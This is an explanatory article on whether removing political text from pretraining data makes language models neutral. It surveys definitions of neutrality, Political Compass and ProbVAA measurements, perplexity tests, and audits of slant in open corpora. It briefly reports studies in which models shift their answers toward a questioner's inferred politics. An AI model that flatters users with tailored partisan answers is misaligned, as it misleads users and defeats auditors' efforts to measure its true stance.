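# Does removing topics from pretraining data make a language model politically neutral?

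## What a neutral model would be, and how a model gets a stance

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and their answers to political questions often lean toward one side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people in the United States rate answers from five widely used models on 20 contested issues. On average, people on the liberal side of an issue rated the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama higher than people on the conservative side did. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.72 for the liberal side and 0.60 for the conservative side on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sides rated Grok's answers about equally.

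Developers can try to correct a lean in two ways. They can leave political text out of the data the model first learns from, or they can train the model afterwards to answer even-handedly. The first way is appealing because a model that never read about abortion or taxation should have no side to take. This reasoning assumes that a model's behaviour stems from its data, an assumption that Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) call widespread in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly describes a model's capabilities as a direct distillation of its training text. In June 2025, Elon Musk was unhappy with the answers of Grok, his company's model. He proposed to have a newer Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and then to retrain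 on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Chinese AI companies already filter training text with lists of politically sensitive keywords, according to press reports cited by Ball and Hackemann (2026) in *Position*, though their aim is conformity with state doctrine.

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to remove political text from a training corpus, train a model on the rest, and measure its stance. A model's stance is the direction and consistency of its answers on contested questions. The available evidence is indirect and comes from counts of political text in open corpora, experiments that added political text or removed some other subject, and comparisons of models before and after later training. How much this evidence proves depends on when in training a stance arises and on what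 a neutral model is expected to do.

### The stages of training

Training starts from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, hold no information about language. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, the procedure minimises the sum over the text of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula doesn't mention politics, but a model can only predict how a newspaper column on rent control continues if its parameters reflect what columnists tend to write about rent control, and in what proportions. A political lean in the text can therefore become a lean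 in the predictions without anyone intending it.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a current example in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. In the next phase, called *midtraining*, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, with more long documents, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The word has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, and some researchers call the same phase annealing. It makes sense to treat midtraining as the last part of pretraining, since the model is still only predicting text.

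Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in training data correlate strongly with those of the models, and that most base models already show this correlation. That makes pretraining a plausible place to intervene, although the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

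*Post-training* covers everything after the base model and produces the *chat model* that the public uses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for the open model of that name. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. For the version with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and midtraining together took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Although post-training is short, it is where a developer defines a good answer, and it can also add or remove a stance.

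### Where a developer can intervene

*Data filtering* comes earliest. The developer removes documents or words before the model is trained on them, either by rule (a list of forbidden keywords, a block on certain websites) or with a second model that classifies each document by content. Ball and Hackemann point out that rules are enough to remove a particular fact or event, but removing a viewpoint requires a classifier. Politics would need both, because a keyword search can easily find the phrase "rent control" but not a complaint about landlords in the middle of a novel.

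A developer can also *upsample*, which means repeating or adding documents of a wanted kind so that they make up more of the data. Someone worried about one-sided columns on rent control could add columns arguing the other side instead of deleting any. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared upsampling with filtering for text about AI rather than politics. Once positive text about AI had been added, filtering out other discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains.

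*Unlearning* changes a trained model's parameters so that it no longer shows some body of knowledge. Preference training, a part of post-training, rewards the answers that human raters prefer, or that another model prefers based on written principles. A developer could have the raters prefer answers on rent control that give the cases for and against it. Developers can also influence a model during use without changing its parameters, usually with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precede the user's question. Researchers also use *activation steering*, which pushes the output in a chosen direction by changing the model's internal numbers while it writes.

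These interventions differ greatly in how much computation they need. Ball and Hackemann say filtering needs a great deal, because the developer must train the model again from scratch, but they call its effect fundamental. Post-training needs less and its effect persists, though other people can train it away or bypass it with cleverly built prompts. Control at the time of use is easy but superficial. The best argument for removal is therefore that it changes the model more deeply. Ball and Hackemann also note that a model cannot produce information that was absent from pretraining unless post-training or the user supplies it. This is exactly what a censor wants, but it may well be a defect for anyone who wants a neutral adviser.

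### Four meanings of "neutral"

US federal guidance doesn't specify which kind of neutrality a developer should aim for. Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model might meet this standard by refusing to discuss politics or by summarizing both sides fairly. Arguably, a model with an unintended political lean might meet it too.

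The term "neutral model" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a user asks whether a city should introduce rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge.

A model can stay **silent** by replying that it does not discuss political questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, list refusal among eight ways to approximate neutrality, and say it is clear and hard to misread. But refusal leaves the user without an answer, and can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A model that refuses only one camp's questions is also biased, even if each refusal looks unbiased on its own. Fisher and colleagues add an older argument from political philosophy that taking no position tends to help the side that is already stronger.

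**Ignorance.** The model has learned nothing about the topic. It might define rent control, from the two words alone, as keeping track of one's rent payments. This can resemble silence, but a silent model may have learned a full set of arguments and a preference among them, which a different instruction would bring out. Perfect removal of the topic from the pretraining data would produce ignorance.

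**Balance.** The model's answer includes the views of both sides. Supporters of a rent cap want tenants to be able to stay in their homes when a neighbourhood grows expensive, while opponents expect a cap to discourage building and repairs and to favour sitting tenants over newcomers. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and including them all makes answers long. Presenting a weak view beside a strong one can also make the weak view seem more credible, a problem known as "both-sidesism".

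**Centrism.** The model recommends a mild cap on rent increases, a little above inflation, with an exemption for new buildings. That is a policy that both a tenants' union and a landlords' association could campaign against. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, writes, "Neutral writing takes no position, left, right, or middle." But a forced-choice test, in which the model must pick an offered answer such as agree or disagree, can give a centrist model and a balanced one the same score.

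### Stray's definition: maximum equal approval

Balance is the meaning that researchers have made most exact. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, a model should give an answer that meets two conditions:

1. as many people as possible on each side would say that it fairly includes their perspective; and
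2. the same percentage of each side would say so.

The first condition rules out an answer that everybody dislikes equally, and the second rules out one that scores high by pleasing only one camp. For the survey question behind the definition, people judge only whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they would have wished for.

Stray arrives at this standard after rejecting two simpler ones. The first is that a model should have no effect on anyone's opinions, which would require it to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might change a user's mind. The second is objectivity, which fails because a writer can mislead with true statements alone, by choosing which ones to include and how to frame them.

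Stray and colleagues later formalised the idea. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the closest scores, measured for example by |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

To test this, the researchers took 200 real questions from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the models' default answers. The researchers had GPT write the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The balanced answers averaged 0.68 approval from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. They came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the next-best type of answer. People gave about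 0.75 to answers that argued their own side, so the balanced answers lost less than a tenth of that approval. On abortion, the balanced answer lost much more, 26% among conservatives, which the researchers attributed to disapproval of including the other side at all.

This is good evidence that balance is attainable and that people will accept it. But the model had been trained on plenty of political text and was plainly instructed to be balanced.

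Both sides can approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues concede this, and chose issues that depend mainly on values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, rather than on facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect raters to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future work. It would only help where at least one side can recognise the error. If tenants and landlords share a mistaken belief about how rent control affects building, both will approve of an answer that repeats it.

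The definition must also specify who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, but would not have a model hedge about the shape of the earth every time the subject comes up. If the user believes the earth is flat, or a policy debate depends on the question, Stray would have the model present the flat-earth case too and let it fail on its merits.

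### Knowledge, disposition and three ways to fail

To give a balanced answer on rent control, a model needs a good deal of *knowledge*: what a cap is, who wants one, and why others object. Whether its answers favour one side depends on its *disposition*, a tendency to answer or act in a certain way. Documents carry both, and people who filter them hope to remove the disposition along with the knowledge. But experiments with biology texts give some reason to treat the two separately. If they are also separable in politics, removal can fail in three ways.

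The first is a *gap*. A model without the arguments cannot present them fairly, so a perfect filter would rule out the kind of answer that did best in the survey. Filtering would also remove facts, such as how much notice a landlord must give a tenant, because they often appear in the same documents as arguments over rents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted words often turn up in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that discards whole documents also removes harmless text.

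Removal could also leave a *hidden prior*, a leaning that comes from the remaining text. Writing about housing, work, family or crime can express an attitude without mentioning a party or a law. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) traced unfair behaviour in models to text that was not toxic and held diverse opinions, but in slightly uneven proportions. A keyword filter would find little to remove in such text. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined datasets that developers use to teach truthfulness, and found that political content made up about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others. If a model leans politically after training on such data, the explicit political content can hardly be the only cause.

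Finally, *brittleness* means that a stance changes as soon as someone puts text about the missing topic in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology from pretraining data and found that the resulting models lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Nobody has shown that political stances behave the same way, but political content easily enters a conversation through the user's wording, a pasted article or a search result. If a model's only information about rent control comes from a tenants' union leaflet in the prompt, it has only the union's arguments to work with.

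## The political compass test and what a score near the centre means

Anyone who filtered politics out of a training corpus would need a test to tell whether the resulting model was neutral. Researchers have most often used the Political Compass Test, a 2001 online questionnaire for people. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, but there is no neutral option. The website turns the answers into a position on two axes, each running from −10 to +10. The economic axis goes from left to right and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, so someone who wants high taxes and few laws on private conduct would probably score below zero on both.

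The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and analysing the scores. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. One, on monopolies, counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social score for a social proposition.

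In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as Brookings' *The politics of AI* reported. Later studies mostly agreed, and newer models show the same lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave the test to six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six scored left of centre, between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Although the lean is easy to reproduce, it is harder to say what the score measures.

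### What models answer when nobody forces a choice

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to a language model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four options. Only three checked their results by any means other than repeating the same prompts.

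The researchers then tested ten models themselves, first showing each one a proposition and the four options without requiring it to choose. Three of the four GPT versions, and an open model called Zephyr, never gave an answer that the test could score. A version of Mistral gave scorable answers most often, about three quarters of the time. Of 100 unscorable answers that the researchers read, 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% were refusals. Many of the answers that the test can't score therefore look like the balance that Stray's definition requires.

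One of the next prompts told the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job", and another added that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no scorable answers, while GPT-3.5 gave them at least 80% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to answer only with the label, but stopped complying when the threats were added. Earlier studies had forced answers in different ways and often hadn't published their prompts, which makes their scores hard to compare.

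Rewording the test's opening question also changed the scores. The researchers wrote ten versions with the same meaning and tried them on the two models that answered most readily. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, so the direction of their lean was more robust than their distance from the centre.

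In the last experiment, the models wrote open-ended texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces, but the prompts still required a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in its own prose. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that some of the earlier "agree" answers came from a tendency to agree with statements and had little to do with politics.

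The models described above were from 2023. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the same survey questions several times and mostly got the same answers. But when they began each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," five of the six models crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test to the right. GPT-5, for example, moved from −1.07 to +0.47. On survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, this sentence moved the models about eight times as far as the matching sentence from a progressive Democrat.

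Törnberg and Schimmel suggest the asymmetry arises because models already treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a liberal answer. In 75% of cases, the models named the option that Democrats favour when asked what the questioner wanted to hear. The sentence about being a Republican may also work as an instruction to play a role, and the researchers accept that this is probably part of the effect. Either way, a model that adapts to its user could give each person a partisan answer and still score near the centre on average across a mixed public.

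### How an empty answer becomes a centrist one

Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, each with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the smallest ones scored near the centre. A score near the centre does not by itself show that a model is neutral.

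A model can also score near the centre because its answers don't depend on the propositions. Random answers average out at (0, 0). In a single run they scatter, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so one run can show a lean that isn't there. A model that always picks the first option on the list will "strongly disagree" with everything and score about (0, +4.36), which looks authoritarian. Careful researchers remove this distortion by reversing the order of the options and averaging the scores, but a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly (0, 0). The smallest model in the study scored just where a model that ignored the propositions would score, in every condition.

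Debevc and colleagues therefore warn that coordinates near the centre "do not prove centrism". As a check, they suggest telling the model to answer as, say, a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian. If its score moves accordingly, the model is responding to the content of the propositions. If it stays in the middle under every role, it probably isn't. A model trained without political text might well fail this check, and its score without a role would then make ignorance look like moderation.

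A habit of agreeing can distort the score too. Törnberg and Schimmel classified the propositions by hand and found 36 that a right-winger would agree with and 20 that a left-winger would, so they expect an agreeable model to score further right. This is hard to reconcile with Debevc and colleagues' formula, under which constant *disagreement* pushes a model towards the authoritarian end. By both accounts, though, a habit without political content can move the score.

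Several later papers tried to fix these faults. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presented the options in both orders, and its unmodified GPT model still scored as left-libertarian. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected multiple-choice answers, which are easy to compare, as well as free-text answers, which are closer to ordinary use. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaced the propositions with thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, so the result depends less on any one phrasing or on a questionnaire writer's choice of issues.

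### ProbVAA and the score S

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) presents the most thorough of the forced-choice methods. Its dataset, ProbVAA, contains 239 statements from voting advice applications in Poland, Hungary, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. These websites ask voters about policies and show them which parties agree. Because real parties have answered the same questions, researchers can compare a model with parties instead of relying on a test designer's idea of left and right.

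In their later study of training data, Ceron and colleagues put each statement to a model as follows:

1. They used six wordings: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a version with the opposite meaning but no "not" in it.
2. They combined each wording with 12 prompts. These were six templates, each in two versions that named the two possible answers in opposite orders. Six wordings times 12 prompts makes 72 versions.
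3. They sampled 30 answers to each version, which makes 2,160 answers per statement.

The score for a statement is S = (A − D)/(A + D), where A is the number of "agree" answers and D the number of "disagree" answers. Two of the six wordings are reversed, so agreement with either of them has to count as disagreement with the original. The table shows what different models would score, counted this way, on the statement that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week.

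| How the model behaves | For free childcare | Against | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it under every wording | 2,160 | 0 | 1 |
| Supports it three times out of four | 1,620 | 540 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin | about 1,080 | about 1,080 | about 0 |
| Always picks the answer named first | 1,080 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything, negations included | 1,440 | 720 | 0.33 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | none |
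| Declines 2,100 times, otherwise supports it | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The model that answers by coin flip would nearly always score within 0.05 of zero, because chance differences mostly average out over 2,160 answers. The model that agrees with everything scores 0.33 only because four wordings point one way and two the other. With equal numbers of each, it would score 0 even though it agreed with contradictory statements. Real models come close to being this inconsistent. In the 2024 study, the researchers compared answers to statements and their negations using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which a consistent respondent would score close to −1 here. Six students averaged −0.69, while the most consistent models scored −0.36 and the least consistent −0.10.

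The formula leaves out declined answers, so S doesn't measure how often a model declined. If a model declines one side more than the other, the remaining answers are also skewed. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found 790 refusals across 11 models, only about 1% of the answers, but the models declined the con side of a topic 2.86 times as often as the pro side.

S also has no value for a balanced answer. For longer answers, the 2024 study recorded whichever of the two permitted labels appeared first as the stance. An answer that gave the case for free childcare and then the case against could therefore count as support just because of the order.

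Averaging over issues adds another way to reach the middle. A model that is firmly left on half the issues and firmly right on the other half averages zero, though most of its users would see a partisan every time they asked. Ceron and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting eight policy areas separately, including the welfare state, migration, and law and order. Within an area they give more weight to statements on which the model is consistent:

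Stance = Σ |rⱼ| (aⱼ rⱼ) / Σ |rⱼ|

Here rⱼ is the score S for statement j, and aⱼ is +1 if agreeing with the statement favours the policy and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose an area has two statements that both favour the policy, and the model scores 1 on the first and −0.1 on the second. A plain average would be 0.45, but the weighted score is 0.99/1.1 = 0.9 because the near-random second answer gets little weight. Scores of 1 and −1 would still cancel out to 0.

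In the 2024 study, the larger models were closest to left-wing parties overall and supported a bigger welfare state, but they also favoured law-and-order policies. A single left–right score would have hidden this combination, which was visible because the study measured policy areas separately.

### Measuring a base model

Removing topics changes the pretraining data, so the base model is the obvious place to look for the effect. But questionnaires work badly on base models, which may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Ceron and colleagues tried several base models in 2024 and got no reliable answers from any. They tested base models again for the training-data study and found weak stances.

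Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided questions entirely. They measured how well a model predicts text that political parties have produced, using a standard quantity called perplexity:

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

P(t) is the probability that the model assigns to the text t, and L is the number of tokens in it. If the model gives each token in the text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A higher perplexity means that the model gives the tokens lower probabilities on average. Lerner and Yvon propose that a politically fair model should have equal perplexity on all parties' texts.

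They applied this to party programmes, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, covering 37 languages. They tested five base models and the chat version of each. Since longer texts were easier to predict per character, they chose samples of similar length from each party for the programmes and national debates.

Researchers ranked five families of parties by how easily a model predicted their programmes in ten languages, from 0 (hardest) to 4 (easiest). A fair model would give each family an average of 2. For the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, social democrats averaged 3.3, conservatives 2.4, socialists and other left parties 2.1, liberals 1.8, and nationalists and the radical right 0.4. The scores do not rise or fall steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, the same model had a perplexity (lower means easier to predict)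 of 17.7 for the main centre-left group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group, compared with 19.7 for the radical left and 21.7 for members outside any group. These results look more like an advantage for large mainstream parties than for the left.

Perplexity has the advantage of working on both base and chat models without forcing them to choose an answer. It also matters in practice, since parties whose speeches the models predicted badly tended to get worse translations. But a model can predict a text well without agreeing with it. Mainstream speeches may be easy to predict because they use stock phrases, or because the model has seen more of them.

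Across the parties in the European Parliament, the perplexities of base models and their chat versions were almost perfectly correlated (0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the others). Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that political fairness comes from pretraining and that later training hardly affects it. Their conclusion is convincing for how well a model predicts party texts but much less so for the stances it takes, because a developer could teach a model to give balanced answers about rent control without changing how well it predicts a manifesto.

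Perplexity would also be a flawed measure of fairness for a model trained without politics. Such a model would presumably predict every party's texts less accurately, and if its perplexity were equally high for all of them, it would score as fair even though it had learned nothing about any party.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 The Washington Post ran a test closer to what users see. It asked six models political questions, had them answer in their own words, and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative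 principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

The best criticism of the test is a replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* It points out that the Post's system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. It also objects to some of the questions, such as one asking whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject the idea. The replication reports the results of removing these features one after another.

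| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That is a reasonable definition of a live dispute, but it also selects the kind of question on which developers try hardest to be even-handed. The drop from 80% to 34% doesn't depend on that choice, because only the prompt changed. The Post's headline figure therefore mostly describes how GPT-5.5 answers when limited to 30 words.

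The Decoder argues that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus, so demanding arguments from both sides on those topics would pressure a model to play down facts.

Counting the arguments on each side can also miss a political lean. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes a hypothetical model that always presents both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. The Post would have scored that model as balanced, while a forced-choice test would have placed it on the left. GPT-5.5 partly fits this description. The LessWrong post reports a second round of scoring, in which two newer models rated the answers for any preference between the sides, with the system prompt and the fringe questions removed. GPT-5.5 now gave arguments from both sides 81.1% of the time, but 72.6% of its answers still showed at least some preference for the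 left, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

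## Three open training corpora: how much political text there is to remove

Most companies that build language models disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't count the political text in it. Three model families are exceptions. OLMo's developers have published its pretraining corpus, Dolma. Falcon 2 was trained largely on RefinedWeb, a public web corpus, and Pythia on another, the Pile. Ceron and colleagues sampled all three corpora and estimated how much of the text leans left or right. Their 2025 paper covered OLMo 2. A 2026 revision covers OLMo 3 and uses a different classifier, so some figures exist in two versions.

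### Counting slanted documents

The Dolma corpus for OLMo 2 takes up 22.4 terabytes, which is too much to classify in full. The researchers drew about 300,000 documents from it at random, and 200,000 each from RefinedWeb and from Dolmino, OLMo 2's midtraining data. For the OLMo data they used reservoir sampling, which reads a corpus once while keeping a sample of N documents. Once the sample is full, the nth document replaces a random member with probability N/n. This gives every document the same chance of selection. The researchers left out code and analysed only English text.

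A language model then labelled each document left, neutral or right, based on partisan wording, support for progressive or conservative policies, and one-sided framing. In the revision, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 both label the documents. A document counts as slanted if either model labels it left or right, and if one labels it left and the other right, Gemma 4's label counts. The neutral label covers non-political text such as recipes as well as balanced or centrist writing about politics, so the audit measures slant rather than political subject matter.

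| Data | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | pretraining, OLMo 2 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | midtraining, OLMo 2 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Dolma 3 | pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| Example answers | post-training, OLMo 2 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference pairs | post-training, OLMo 2 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

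Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The imbalance also appears in a second count that didn't rely on the classifier. Among Dolma 3 documents from news outlets with a known lean, 85.9% came from left-leaning outlets.

The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Dolma 3 looks more even than the older Dolma, but the new classifier may be the reason. On hand-labelled news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it made the same mistakes on Dolma 3 and never flagged a neutral document, the true shares would be about 6.5% left and 2.9% right. The revision repeats the previous version's counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, so those figures apparently come from the old classifier and are hard to compare with Dolma 3's.

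A smaller share of documents is slanted in OLMo 3's post-training data (2.46%) than in the pretraining corpora (5.4% on average), but the slant is more heavily to the left. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference pairs, compared with at most 2.6 in any pretraining corpus in the revision. Filtering only the pretraining data would leave these post-training documents in place. Some of them probably teach the model to handle offensive requests, since "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respect" are among the top words of their common topics. Deleting them as political could weaken that training.

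### Where each side's text comes from

Blogs supply much of both the left-leaning and the right-leaning text. Among the 25 largest sources in OLMo 2's Dolma, blogs account for 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones. Prominent news outlets account for 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. That gap is wider in the more selective midtraining data, where such outlets account for 14% of the left-leaning documents and 1% of the right-leaning ones.

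Blocking partisan news sites would therefore remove little of the slanted text. The sample from OLMo 2's Dolma has 3,110 documents from outlets with a known lean, but the classifier labelled 17,434 documents left or right. Even if every article from those outlets were slanted, blocking them would remove at most 18% of the slanted documents. Blocking the large blog hosts would remove more, but it would also remove many blogs on nonpolitical subjects such as gardening.

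Ceron and colleagues also grouped the slanted documents by topic. Left- and right-leaning documents often cover the same topics, such as climate protection, the federal government and relations with China, but frame them differently. Left-leaning documents call for urgent change, guided by science and aimed at equity. Right-leaning documents stress stability and national sovereignty, and advocate cautious reform through technology or deregulation.

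Other topics appear mostly on one side. Minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy are more typical of the left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws, Christianity and the legal side of abortion are more typical of the right-leaning ones. Deleting topics could therefore tilt a corpus even if nobody considered the opinions in it. For example, removing everything about gun laws and Christianity would remove more text from the right than from the left.

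### Does the lean of the data explain the lean of the models?

The researchers compared the data with the models on eight policy areas. They tested the models with the repeated agree-or-disagree questions of ProbVAA, and used another classifier to label each slanted document as supporting or opposing the policy. The table gives the classifier's counts for OLMo 2's Dolma. Net support is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum.

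| Policy area | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 |
| Expanded welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 |
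| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 |

Models mostly favour and oppose the same policies as their training data. Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation over the eight areas is 0.88 in the revision and 0.87 in the previous version. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between model and data, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

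This is weaker evidence than it looks, because supporting the policy is the left-wing position in the first four rows and the right-wing position in the last four. A model that took the left-wing side with equal strength in every area might score 0.5 in the first four and −0.5 in the others. Its scores would reflect nothing about where Dolma leans strongly or weakly, yet their correlation with the net support in the table would be 0.93, higher than the 0.88 that the researchers found for the real OLMo 2 base model and Dolma. A high correlation therefore shows that the data and the model both lean left, but it is little evidence that the model reproduces the data's pattern of stronger and weaker leanings. Recoding every area so that left is positive would give a stricter test. Law and order does have the weakest stance in most of the datasets and in most of the models, which suggests a closer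 match.

Each correlation is also based on only eight areas, so the estimates are imprecise. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb the correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile it is 0.66, and the interval includes zero. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its answers slightly favour restricting migration, although slightly more Pile documents oppose restriction than support it. The other five pairings all come from OLMo 3, so the average reflects that family more than models in general.

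The comparison also cannot show whether a model resembles its own corpus more than the others. The stances of the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997, so each model would match another model's data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues infer that ordinary curation leaves the political direction of web text intact, which would help explain why models from different companies lean alike. They do find that the strength of Dolma 3's stances on foreign policy and free markets differs significantly from that of both RefinedWeb and the Pile.

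The researchers also think the match between data and model arises mainly in pretraining. OLMo 3's base model leans the same way as the later versions, and the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 after the model learns from example answers. But base models answer political questions inconsistently, and studies of national bias find that it comes from post-training. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

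### Court cases and the C4 corpus

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with narrower questions, using 32 US Supreme Court cases from a public opinion survey. One case was about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled that they could not, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed.

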